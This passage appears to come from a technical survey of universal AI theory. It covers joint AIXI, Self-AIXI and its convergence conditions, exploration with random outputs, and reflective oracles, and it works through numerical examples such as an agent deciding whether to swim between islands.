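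An evidential agent may not need the overall probability. Rabinowicz suggests that it could have probabilities for consequences given acts without having any for the acts themselves. However, other assumptions can still determine the probabilities of the acts. In Newcomb's problem, let $x$ be the probability of taking one box and $y$ the probability that the closed box is full. If the predictor is 99 per cent reliable in both directions, then $x = 0.01 + 0.98y$ and $y = 0.01 + 0.98x$, so both must be one half. Levi, by contrast, denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem, because deriving the evidential recommendation from the predictor's reliability gives the agent's options probabilities.

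AIXI satisfies Levi's ban on assigning probabilities to one's current options, since it gives its outputs no probabilities, while an agent that plans with a joint mixture violates the ban at every step. Levi does let agents assign probabilities to their later choices, as they would to other people's. Rabinowicz doubts that the betting argument permits this exception, because a bet offered today on next week's choice is itself a current option, and taking it makes that choice more likely. A probability for next week's choice would then determine a probability for taking the bet today, which Levi forbids.

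## Joint AIXI: one universal predictor for outputs and percepts

The most direct way to give AIXI probabilities for its own outputs is to replace its environment mixture with a joint mixture and change nothing else. Hutter raised this possibility in 2003 under the heading "Actions as random variables". He had ruled out every alternative to AIXI's mixture except treating the outputs as universally distributed random variables too and conditioning on them. His 2009 survey repeated the suggestion and listed it nineteenth among 28 open problems, in rough order of importance. People usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it when they took it up in 2025 under the name joint AIXI.

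### From a joint mixture to an environment

The joint mixture is the weighted sum $\rho(h)=\sum_\lambda w_\lambda\,\lambda(h)$ over all lower semicomputable universes. To plan, the agent turns it into an environment by conditioning on the output at every step and multiplying the results:

$$\mathrm{env}(\rho)(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\rho(e_i\mid h_{<i},a_i)$$

The product leaves out the factors $\rho(a_i\mid h_{<i})$, which are the agent's predictions of its own outputs. Joint AIXI then plans with $\mathrm{env}(\rho)$ exactly as AIXI plans with $\xi$. It has a self-model but does not use it to predict its later outputs.

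The outputs still affect its predictions, through the weights of the universes:

$$\rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a),\qquad w(\lambda\mid h,a)=\frac{w_\lambda\,\lambda(ha)}{\rho(ha)}$$

The probability $\lambda(ha)$ has as factors the probabilities that $\lambda$ assigned to each output so far, including the one under consideration, which makes joint AIXI an evidential agent.

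The effect builds up over time. Suppose universe C, with prior weight 0.999, produces outputs by coin flips and always copies each output into the percept. Universe S, with prior weight 0.001, follows a fixed script of eleven outputs, copies the first ten into the percepts, and ends after the eleventh. If the agent's first ten outputs match the script, every percept so far had probability one under both universes. But each output had probability one half under C and one under S, so the odds of S have grown by a factor of 1,024 and its weight is now 0.51. If the eleventh output also matches, the weight of S rises to 0.67, which is then the probability that no percept follows. If the eleventh output differs from the script, S is ruled out and that probability is zero. In AIXI, the corresponding environment, which copies ten outputs and then stops, would keep a weight of 0.001 whatever the agent's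 outputs were.

Outputs are evidence about the environment only because some universes tie a particular policy to a particular environment. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a mixture that pairs every policy with every environment and multiplies their prior weights. When the agent conditions, the policy factors cancel, leaving AIXI's mixture $\xi$ up to a constant factor. In the example with rewards of 0.9 and 0, this would add two universes, each combining the agent of one original universe with the environment of the other. With a weight of one quarter on each of the four universes, conditioning on *a* leaves the two environments equally likely, just as intervening does. Every such pair is itself a universe, so $\rho$ dominates the independent mixture. One might therefore expect joint AIXI to learn anything that AIXI can.

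In the terminology of the sequential decision theories, joint AIXI is action-evidential, meaning it conditions on its past and current outputs but not on outputs it intends to emit later. Wyeth and Hutter call this somewhat short-sighted. A variant in Hutter's 2005 book can be read as an attempt to update on intended outputs in advance, but they report that it does not satisfy the conditions for a chronological semimeasure.

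### An environment that only copies

In the test case, the output is one bit, there is no observation, and the reward equals the output. AIXI learns this environment whatever it outputs. If this environment has a weight of 0.01 in $\xi$, the product of the probabilities that $\xi$ gives to the actual percepts never falls below 0.01, so $\xi$ can give the actual percept a probability of 0.9 or less on at most 43 steps.

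In his survey, Hutter asked whether Solomonoff's mixture, as a passive predictor, would learn to predict the even bits of a sequence if each one repeats the bit before it and the odd bits follow no computable rule. A child would soon learn this pattern, but in 2009 nobody knew whether the mixture would. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) answered the question, and the answer also decides the matter for joint AIXI. The paper was motivated by classification, where a learner sees images of characters paired with labels. The labels may follow from the images by a simple rule even if no simple process generates the images. Wyeth and Hutter apply the result with outputs in place of the images and percepts in place of the labels.

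The mixture can fail. There is a sequence in which every even bit copies the preceding one, yet the probability $M$ gives to the copied bit does not converge to one. The proof uses the fact that a semimeasure may leave some probability unassigned.

1. Fix a number $n$ and start with an empty string $z$. Run the approximation of $M$ from below. Whenever one continuation of $z$ turns out to have a probability above $2^{-n}$, append the other bit.
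2. Each extension abandons more than $2^{-n}$ of the total probability, so the string stops growing at some point. Both of its continuations then have a probability of at most $2^{-n}$.
3. The string itself is not improbable, because a short program that contains only $n$ can carry out the procedure, print $z$ as it grows and then wait forever. This gives $z$ a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, and $K(n)$ is at most about $2\log_2 n$.
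4. Join infinitely many such strings together, making each one extreme enough to overcome the influence of everything before it. Then double every bit, so that each output is followed by its copy.

With $n=32$ and constants ignored, $z$ has probability at least $2^{-10}$, and its two continuations together have probability at most $2^{-31}$. The chance that any further bit follows is therefore at most about one in two million. Doubling the bits weakens this effect but does not remove it. Adding a fixed number of bits to any program that prints a string and stops can turn it into one that prints the doubled string up to the last output and stops there. So at infinitely many steps, at least some fixed fraction of the weight belongs to programs that never print the percept.

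The universe with coin-flip outputs and copied percepts is in the mixture and predicts every percept correctly, but it loses to the program that printed $z$ and went silent because each output halves its probability. The string $z$ must be at least about $n$ bits long, since random noise alone gives the continuations of any shorter string too much probability. For $n=32$, the copying universe contributes at most about $2^{-32}$, compared with $2^{-10}$ for the program that printed $z$. AIXI's copying environment loses no weight this way, because it never has to predict an output.

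Infinitely many factors in the product stay below some fixed number less than one, so the total probability that $\mathrm{env}(\rho)$ assigns to the percepts that actually occur shrinks to zero. AIXI's mixture $\xi$ keeps that probability above a positive constant. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that $\mathrm{env}(\rho)$ does not dominate $\xi$, even though $\rho$ dominates the independent mixture from which $\xi$ can be derived, so conditioning does not preserve dominance in this case.

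### Silence and error

Lattimore and colleagues note that, despite this failure, the probability of the right bit stays above a positive constant at every step. Almost all the missing probability goes to the hypothesis that the sequence has ended, so a predictor that guesses the more probable bit would eventually get all the copies right.

Missing probability can still harm an agent that maximises reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* showed that such an agent treats missing probability as a chance of death. Suppose joint AIXI is in the copying environment with $\gamma=0.9$, and it assigns probability 0.7 to the history ending after output 1 but sees no such risk after output 0. If it expects to collect every reward afterwards, output 1 is worth at most 0.3 and output 0 is worth 0.9, so it chooses output 0 and gives up a reward to avoid a danger that does not exist.

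Solomonoff had his own remedy for missing probability, which was to divide it out at every step:

$$\hat\rho(x\mid h)=\frac{\rho(x\mid h)}{\sum_{x'}\rho(x'\mid h)}$$

If the right bit has a probability of 0.3, the wrong one 0.001 and no further bit 0.699, normalising raises the probability of the right bit to 0.997. Most researchers had kept the unnormalised mixture for convenience, and the choice hardly mattered in other results, but it decides the outcome here. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if a computable rule predicts certain bits of a sequence, infinitely often and without a mistake, the normalised probability of those bits converges to one, even if the remaining bits are arbitrary.

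The proof relies on the fact that running a program reveals when it first prints a bit that breaks the rule, whereas no general method can tell when it has printed its last bit. Lattimore and colleagues cut off every rule-breaking program at its first error, so that these programs behave like ones that each print one finite string and halt. The probability of a wrong continuation is therefore at most a constant times the probability that a random program prints exactly the string ending in the wrong bit and halts. Changing the last bit of a string alters this halting probability by at most a constant factor, so a bound of the same form holds using the string that ends in the right bit. By a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, unpublished at the time, the halting programs' share of the total probability shrinks to zero along any infinite sequence. The probability of the wrong bit therefore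 vanishes relative to that of the right one. The only other possibility is that the program prints no further bits, and normalising removes it.

Wyeth and Hutter extend this to agents. In every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, and for any sequence of outputs, the normalised joint mixture comes to predict the percepts correctly as long as they keep arriving. The agent loses little by normalising, since a universe can still describe death as a state with a reward of 0 forever. Normalising also doesn't make prediction harder to compute, since the conditional probabilities can only be approximated in the limit with or without it.

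The guarantee covers only the percepts that follow the outputs actually emitted, and it gives no convergence rate. Lattimore and colleagues ask whether the total error might be at most proportional to the complexity of the rule, but they do not prove it. Even with such a bound, individual errors could come late. Hutter gives a lower bound of roughly $2^{-K(t)}$ on the probability that the unnormalised mixture assigns to the wrong bit at step $t$, and he conjectures that a similar bound holds after normalising. At step 1,048,576, for example, the error could still be a fraction of one per cent, because that number is $2^{20}$ and so has a short description.

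### Who would choose such outputs

The bad output sequence in the copying environment must be uncomputable, because Solomonoff's mixture learns every computable sequence. More generally, if a lower semicomputable policy produces the outputs, that policy and the environment together form a universe on the list. The joint mixture then has a grain of truth, and the ordinary convergence results apply. But joint AIXI's policy need not be lower semicomputable. It chooses outputs by maximising over its beliefs rather than sampling from them, so the process that generates its history may not be among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about its outputs, so they treated the outputs as an adversary's choices.

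This is a cautious assumption, and the negative result is weaker than it may look because nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever emit one of the bad sequences. In the copying environment, the best policy is to output 1 forever, which produces a computable history that the mixture learns easily. A bad sequence must contain infinitely many zeros, since any sequence with only finitely many is computable. The agent loses a reward with each zero, so a good agent would not emit such a sequence. But mistaken predictions can make zeros look attractive, as when output 1 appears to carry a risk of death, so we cannot assume that joint AIXI would act well either. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it learns to act well in reasonable environments.

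Even if Joint AIXI learned to predict its percepts, this would answer only part of the objection to conditioning. It uses all its past outputs as evidence, like the imitating models that treated their own guesses as an expert's. The usefulness of that evidence depends on how well its universes describe an agent that maximises reward.

### Reweighting on percepts alone

Wyeth and Hutter suggest, in an aside, a different mixture that they consider arguably more natural. Joint AIXI averages the universes first and then conditions the average on the output. The alternative conditions within each universe first and averages afterwards:

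$$\bar\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_\lambda w_\lambda\,\mathrm{env}(\lambda)(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The weight of a universe now changes only by the factor $\lambda(e\mid h,a)$ when a percept arrives, so predicting the agent's outputs well does not increase a universe's weight.

The mixture nevertheless contains evidential reasoning, because a single universe can be a mixture. For example, we can add a third hypothesis, J, an even mixture of the two earlier universes with base rewards of 0.9 and 0. Under J, the outputs have the values that conditioning gives, 0.81 for *a* and 0.19 for *b*. The two original universes, equally weighted, give the values under intervening, 0.45 and 0.55. If J has weight $v$ and the other two split the rest equally, *a* is worth $0.45+0.36v$ and *b* is worth $0.55-0.36v$, so the agent emits *a* once $v$ exceeds about 0.14.

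The next percept tests J's prediction. If $v$ starts at 0.2 and the agent emits *a*, J gives universe 1 a probability of 0.9. The weight of J then rises to 0.31 if the percept reveals universe 1 and falls to 0.05 if it reveals universe 2. Wyeth and Hutter describe the mixture as giving some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory but updating those weights by the causal standard.

It also dominates both $\mathrm{env}(\rho)$ and $\xi$, because each is the environment part of a universe in the sum. The joint mixture $\rho$ is lower semicomputable, so it is one of those universes, and its environment part is $\mathrm{env}(\rho)$. Another is AIXI's mixture paired with a policy of coin flips, whose environment part is $\xi$. Because of the dominance over $\xi$, the usual bound on total prediction error holds for any outputs, in both stochastic and deterministic environments, a guarantee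 that joint AIXI lacks.

However, the sum assigns no probabilities to outputs, so the agent no longer has a self-model. A universe that gives some output probability zero has no prediction for what follows that output. Because the sum is built from conditional probabilities, it may be harder to compute than $\xi$. Wyeth and Hutter do not analyse the agent that would plan with the sum.

### The open questions

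For the normalised joint mixture, the main gap is the stochastic case, such as when the percept copies the output with probability 0.9 instead of always. The deterministic proof cuts each program off at its first error, which doesn't work here because no single percept counts as an error. Lattimore and colleagues expected this case to need a different approach. Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to it.

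A smaller gap concerns rules that abstain by never finishing. Lattimore and colleagues extend their theorem to rules that may run forever on other sequences, as long as they always finish on the actual one. They suspect the theorem fails for a rule that runs forever whenever it has no prediction. For example, suppose a sequence has a one for each program that halts and a zero for each that doesn't. A rule can predict the ones by running each program, but it never returns an answer for the zeros.

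Whether $\xi$ dominates $\mathrm{env}(\rho)$ is also unsettled. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that it does not, because treating outputs as evidence should sometimes help prediction. If they are right, neither AIXI nor joint AIXI has the uniformly better predictor.

Wyeth announced the results in May 2025, describing them as easy corollaries of the work on selected bits and inviting theorists to strengthen them. His next proposal, *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025), instead combines action-evidential planning with reflective oracles, which enlarge the class of hypotheses enough to include the agent, so its outputs no longer need to be treated as an adversary's. For the original class of universes, Wyeth and Hutter think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's decision to invent a separate mixture over environments.

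## Self-AIXI: a learned prediction of one's own later outputs

Joint AIXI has a self-model but ignores it when planning, because it assumes that it will choose every later output well. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which plans with its self-model. It optimises only its next output and predicts the later ones from experience.

Catt and colleagues took the idea of self-prediction from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero. These programs search through possible moves, then train a neural network to predict the move that the search selected, so the next search starts from better guesses. AIXI plans from scratch after every percept and keeps nothing from its earlier planning. The game-playing programs work well, but they saw little theory to explain when self-prediction leads to optimal behaviour.

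### Two mixtures and one maximum

Self-AIXI has the same environment mixture $\xi$ as AIXI. It also has a second mixture, $\zeta$, over a class $\mathcal{P}$ of policies that it might be following:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \omega(\pi\mid ha)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

Here $\omega$ is the weight of a policy. Percepts change only the weights of environments, and outputs change only the weights of policies. The agent's outputs are therefore evidence about its policy but not about its environment, whereas in joint AIXI they can also be evidence about the environment.

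The value of an output assumes that the self-model governs everything after it:

$$Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)=\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\big((1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma V^\zeta_\xi(hae)\big),\qquad V^\zeta_\xi(h)=\sum_a \zeta(a\mid h)\,Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$$

Self-AIXI emits the output with the highest $Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$. AIXI's formula differs only in the second equation, which takes a maximum over outputs instead of an average. AIXI therefore evaluates each output as if it will choose the best output at every later step, while Self-AIXI uses its self-model's predictions of its later outputs.

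In the earlier example of the coin under a cup, AIXI valued peeking at 1 because it assumed that it would then name the side it had seen. Suppose Self-AIXI's self-model assigns a probability of 0.9 to naming the correct side after peeking. Peeking is then worth 0.9 and waiting at most 0.8, so the agent peeks. It then compares the two possible guesses, which are worth 1 and 0, and names the correct side. If the game repeats with new coins, each correct guess raises the weight of policies that guess correctly after peeking, and the value of peeking rises towards 1.

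Self-AIXI is meant to improve by choosing the best output at each step and learning from those choices. The best output is worth at least as much as the average of the outputs its self-model predicts. As the self-model learns from these choices, the next comparison starts from a better prediction. With a rich enough class of policies, the self-model can also learn that the agent keeps improving.

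Averages are also easier to estimate than chains of maxima. An agent can draw outputs from $\zeta$ and percepts from $\xi$ to simulate one future, record its discounted reward and repeat. Averaging the rewards from a thousand such futures estimates a value between 0 and 1 with a standard error of at most 0.016, however long each future is. AIXI cannot do this because it must first work out the best output at each point in the simulated future. With universal classes, both agents remain uncomputable. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of the two in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

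An earlier design, Hibbard's (2014) self-modelling agent, has no model of later outputs at all. Hibbard proposed it for a case that AIXI's planning cannot handle, in which an agent with limited computing power considers acquiring more. The agent cannot simulate what it would compute with the extra power because it does not yet have that power. Instead, it calculates how much utility followed each of its past outputs, learns to predict that figure, and emits the output with the highest prediction, without looking further ahead. Hibbard compares this to predicting how strong a chess program will become with a deeper search, which people can do from past ratings before anyone builds the stronger program.

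### The convergence claim

Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. If $\pi_S$ is Self-AIXI's policy and $V^*_\xi$ is the value AIXI achieves under the mixture $\xi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\xi(h)-V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h)\big]\to 0$$

where the expectation covers the histories that Self-AIXI produces in the true environment. Both values are calculated from AIXI's beliefs, so the theorem does not promise good behaviour where those beliefs are bad. An agent that matches AIXI under a dogmatic prior can be as stuck as AIXI is. To compare the two agents' real performance, Catt and colleagues add the assumption that $\xi$ also comes to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI's policy took over from Self-AIXI's history.

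The proof first shows that the self-model $\zeta$ learns to predict the agent's outputs along its own history. This follows from the convergence theorem for mixtures, which applies to outputs as well as percepts, if $\pi_S$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}$. Following the self-model then has almost as much value as following $\pi_S$, so optimising the current output gains almost nothing over the self-model's prediction.

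The proof then has to get from "no single change of output helps" to "no change of plan helps", which does not follow in general. Catt and colleagues assume a condition that fills the gap. Let $\Delta(h)=V^*_\xi(h)-V^\zeta_\xi(h)$ be the shortfall of the self-model from AIXI after history $h$. As the proof uses it, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\le(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac1\gamma$$

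The left side uses the output that leads to the largest shortfall, and the right side uses the output the agent emits. With $\gamma=0.9$, the left side may exceed the right by at most about 11 per cent. Under this condition, if the gain from a single change is below $\beta$, the total shortfall is below $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$, which goes to zero as $\beta$ does. The published paper calls a policy that meets the condition "sensible off-policy", while later authors write "reasonable off-policy". Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in exotic classes of environments.

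They also prove that if some sequence of policies becomes optimal in every environment of the class, Self-AIXI does too. The theorem requires the self-model's value to be at least as high as the values of those policies, up to a difference that shrinks to zero. They had not found interesting classes that meet this condition.

### When the policy class leaves the agent out

The requirement that $\pi_S$ belong to $\mathcal{P}$ is hard to meet. Suppose $\mathcal{P}$ contains only two policies, one that emits *a* with probability 0.9 at every step and one that emits *b* with probability 0.9. They start with equal weights. The environment rewards alternation, so the agent emits *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* and so on. Before each *a*, the self-model gives that output a probability of 0.5. The *a* then raises the weight of the first policy to 0.9, so the self-model gives the following *b* a probability of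 only 0.18. The *b* makes the weights equal again, so the self-model's predictions never improve.

Adding the alternating policy would solve this case, but as with AIXI, adding policies by hand does not work in general. Catt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not constructed a class that contains its own Self-AIXI policy. They expect the agent to perform well if the class contains a policy close to the optimal one, but leave the details to later work.

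Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) closed this gap in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They used reflective oracles to build a policy class that contains a version of Self-AIXI that may choose at random between equally good outputs. They did not try to justify the off-policy condition, and noted that nobody had shown that it holds for any combination of policy and environment classes.

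### Sink or swim

Wyeth calls the off-policy condition "inscrutable" and says that it essentially assumes the conclusion. He illustrates the problem with an example he credits to a contributor called Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose staying ashore is worth 0.5, jumping in and swimming 1, and jumping in and sinking 0, all measured from the shore. As long as the agent stays ashore, it faces the same choice at every step. AIXI jumps because its inner maximum selects swimming. Self-AIXI values jumping at $p$, the probability its self-model assigns to swimming after a jump, so it jumps only if $p$ is above 0.5.

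Suppose $p$ is 0.4. The agent stays ashore, although it would certainly swim if it were in the water, because it would then compare a value of 1 for swimming with 0 for sinking. Its environment mixture is correct about the sea and the other island, and its only error is in predicting its own next choice.

Staying ashore may not correct the mistake. Suppose the 0.4 comes from two policies that each jump one time in a hundred. After jumping, the first policy, with weight 0.4, swims, and the second, with weight 0.6, sinks. Both give staying ashore a probability of 0.99 at each step, so their relative weights don't change while the agent stays ashore. The self-model's predictions about staying ashore keep coming true, and the agent never finds out that it would have swum.

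The off-policy condition excludes this case only because it excludes every self-model that keeps the agent ashore. After one more step on the island, the shortfall is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After a jump, the shortfall discounted back to the shore is $1-p$. Because $1+\alpha$ is below $1/\gamma$, the condition requires $1-p$ to be less than 0.5, so $p$ must be above 0.5. An agent with such a $p$ would have jumped, so assuming the condition here means assuming that the agent already trusts itself to swim.

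As Wyeth notes, the problem resembles AIXI's failure to try outputs that might lead into a trap. He finds this one more jarring because the agent could simply plan to swim. Full planning would remove the doubt, but it would also commit the agent to believing that it controls all its later outputs. For a machine whose hardware may fail in the water, $p=0.4$ could be a sensible estimate.

### Whether the self-model updates on the output under consideration

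The value formula that Catt and colleagues published contains an error, which Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues corrected. The published version averages the values of an output under each policy, using the weights the policies had before that output:

$$\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$$

The corrected version replaces $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ with $\omega(\pi\mid ha)$, so the output $a$ being considered counts as evidence about which policy the agent follows. The earlier recursive formula already does this, because it predicts the next output from a history that includes $a$.

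Suppose the agent chooses only once between staying and jumping. Policy 1, with weight 0.8, jumps with probability 0.1 and then swims. Policy 2, with weight 0.2, jumps with probability 0.9 and then sinks. Staying is still worth 0.5.

| Formula | Weight of policy 1 | Weight of policy 2 | Value of jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Corrected | 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31 | 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69 | 0.31 |

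The agent jumps under the published formula and stays under the corrected one, because the sinking policy jumps far more often. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues say the published formula makes Self-AIXI a one-step causal decision theorist, whereas the corrected one makes it an evidential decision theorist. The evidence is only about the agent's own policy, because the two mixtures remain separate.

They consider the published formula a slip because it conflicts with the rest of the paper, and the conflict appears in this example. Policy 1 is worth 0.55 and policy 2 is worth 0.05, so following the self-model is worth 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.45. The self-model gives jumping an overall probability of 0.26. With the corrected value of jumping, the average over outputs is 0.26 × 0.31 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.45. The convergence proof assumes that these two calculations agree, but with the published value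 the average is 0.58.

The correction does not improve the agent's choice here. Neither policy picks the best output once the agent is in the water, and under the published formula the agent happens to choose the jump, which would have worked. The correction also limits what the agent gains from having its true policy in the class. If the agent always stays ashore, its true policy gives jumping probability zero, so supposing a jump removes that policy from the mixture. The value of jumping then depends entirely on policies the agent does not follow.

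### Planning a few steps further

Meulemans and colleagues adopt the same method for agents with a joint mixture $\rho$, in which beliefs about the agent and beliefs about the world can depend on each other. Their one-step planner optimises the current output and uses $\rho$ to predict both later outputs and later percepts. They also define a planner that optimises $k$ outputs in a row before it relies on the self-model:

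$$Q^k_\rho(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}_\rho(hae,a')\,\Big|\,h,a\Big]$$

With $k=1$, this is the one-step planner. With $k=2$, the agent solves the sink-or-swim problem because it optimises the jump and the choice in the water together.

A longer crossing brings the problem back. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, the agent has to make five correct strokes after the jump, any wrong stroke drowns it, and the self-model gives each correct stroke a probability of 0.8. A one-step planner values the jump at $0.8^5\approx0.33$ and stays. A two-step planner chooses the first stroke itself, so it values the jump at $0.8^4\approx0.41$ and also stays. A three-step planner values the jump at $0.8^3\approx0.51$ and jumps, but it would stay if the crossing took more strokes or the self-model gave correct strokes lower probabilities.

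Meulemans and colleagues explain informally why every such planner should nevertheless approach full planning. The self-model learns to predict a $k$-step planner. Adding $k$ steps of planning to that prediction gives the equivalent of $2k$ steps, which the self-model then learns to predict. This works where the agent can observe its own planning, but it gives the self-model no data about strokes in water that the agent never enters.

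Their convergence result therefore requires more than a grain of truth. Like Catt and colleagues, they add off-policy assumptions, but theirs concern the joint mixture. A joint mixture can fail off-policy in more ways, because its predictions may be wrong about the agent's later outputs, the world's response, or how the two are connected.

### Occasional random outputs

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the off-policy condition by making the agent explore. With probability $1-\tau$, their version of Self-AIXI emits the output $a^*$ with the highest value. With probability $\tau$, it picks an output at random from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of available ones:

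$$\pi_S(a\mid h)=(1-\tau)\,[a=a^*]+\frac{\tau}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

The bracket equals 1 if $a$ is $a^*$ and 0 otherwise. With two outputs and $\tau=0.01$, each output has probability at least 0.005.

A self-model that is nearly right about the whole future then can't be badly wrong about what follows a jump, because a jump has a probability of 0.005. Suppose the self-model's probability for any event is within 0.0001 of the true policy's. After a jump, the self-model's probability of swimming is off by at most 2 × 0.0001 / 0.005 = 0.04. The true probability is 0.995, because the agent might still sink at random, so the self-model's probability is at least 0.955 and the agent jumps. The true policy also stays in the mixture when the agent supposes a jump, because that policy now sometimes jumps.

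The same argument covers longer departures from the agent's usual behaviour. Kim and Lee bound how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. The bound is a discounted sum of the gains available from changing a single output at each point on the path a better policy would follow, plus a negligible remainder for distant steps. Random outputs give every finite stretch of that path a positive probability, so the self-model becomes accurate along it and the gains become small. Catt and colleagues had to assume this step.

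The theorem is that, with probability one, the agent's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value in the true environment. The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on $\tau$ because the agent never stops producing random outputs. The steps of the proof imply that the remaining shortfall is at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.02 for $\tau=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Kim and Lee still assume a grain of truth, meaning that the true environment belongs to the environment class and the agent's policy, including its random outputs, belongs to the policy class. Reflective oracles can supply such classes.

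This guarantee is in one respect stronger than AIXI's. Kim and Lee cite a proof by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can meet this standard in general environments when $\varepsilon$ is below one quarter. Random outputs would also free an agent from the dogmatic prior by making it test its belief that deviating from its policy leads to hell.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long any of this takes. If each unusual output has a probability of 0.005, a particular sequence of five has a probability of about one in 320 billion. An agent that has to learn about such a sequence from its own random behaviour could wait far longer than any practical task lasts.

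Kim and Lee developed the argument for another agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment. Like Hibbard's agent, it learns to predict the total reward that follows each output, but it too emits random outputs. Its guarantee covers only histories it produced itself. If another policy produced the history, AIQI can learn which outputs were best for that policy, and those may not be best for AIQI.

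### Where mistakes are irreversible

Random outputs do the most harm where a single mistake is permanent. Suppose an agent chooses between two outputs at every step and knows that one of them is fatal. With $\tau=0.01$, it still emits the fatal output with probability 0.005 per step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.7 per cent, and it eventually dies with probability 1.

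The theorem still holds, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the present history onwards. Once the agent is dead, the best achievable value is 0 and the agent achieves it. Catt and colleagues had avoided this kind of standard, comparing Self-AIXI with AIXI instead of with the true optimum, partly because earlier work had shown that agents that meet the usual standards of asymptotic optimality die with certainty.

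A smaller $\tau$ delays the accident but also slows learning, and the proof needs $\tau$ to stay above zero. Another precaution would be to exempt outputs that the agent expects to be fatal. That would protect an agent that is right about the danger. But in sink or swim, the agent gives drowning a probability of 0.6 when it would have swum, so the exemption could keep it ashore permanently.

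## Reflective oracles and inductors: how an agent can be among its own hypotheses

A short program shows why it is hard for an agent to predict itself. The program queries a predictor about which bit the program will output, then outputs the other bit, so a predictor that always gives a definite answer is always wrong about this program.

Ordinary rational agents can end up in the same position. In matching pennies, two players each show *a* or *b*. The first player wins if the outputs match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player could predict the first's output, it would show the opposite, but if the first player could predict that, it would change its output. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither run finishes.

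More computing power alone does not let an agent be among its own hypotheses. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals which programs stop, works for ordinary programs but not for programs that use the oracle itself. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that the same problem arises for every deterministic oracle. The best predictor over all programs that use a given oracle needs a stronger oracle to compute its predictions, and programs that use the stronger oracle form a larger class.

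Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, escape this regress by letting the oracle answer some questions at random.

### An oracle that may flip a coin

Consider programs that can flip coins and consult an oracle $O$. A query names a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability above $p$. The program $T$ may consult the same oracle. Write $\lambda_T(1\mid x)$ for the probability that $T$ outputs 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

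$$\lambda_T(1\mid x)>p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers } 1,\qquad \lambda_T(0\mid x)>1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers } 0.$$

In the remaining cases it may answer at random, with fresh randomness on each call.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below one half, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, making $q$ equal to one. If $q$ were above one half, the same reasoning would make it zero. Only $q=1/2$ is consistent. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the threshold it asked about, and at the threshold the oracle may answer randomly. If the program asks about 0.7 instead, the oracle has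 to answer 1 with probability 0.3, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever without output. The definition forces the oracle to answer 1 for every $p$ below 0.3 and 0 for every $p$ above 0.5. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle also has a single cut-off between 0.3 and 0.5, and it answers 1 below the cut-off and 0 above it. If the cut-off is 0.45, the oracle in effect treats the program as one that always stops and outputs 1 with probability 0.45. This completion of the program turns a semimeasure into an ordinary probability measure. Anyone with access to the oracle can locate the cut-off to within a millionth in twenty queries by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

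### Why such an oracle exists

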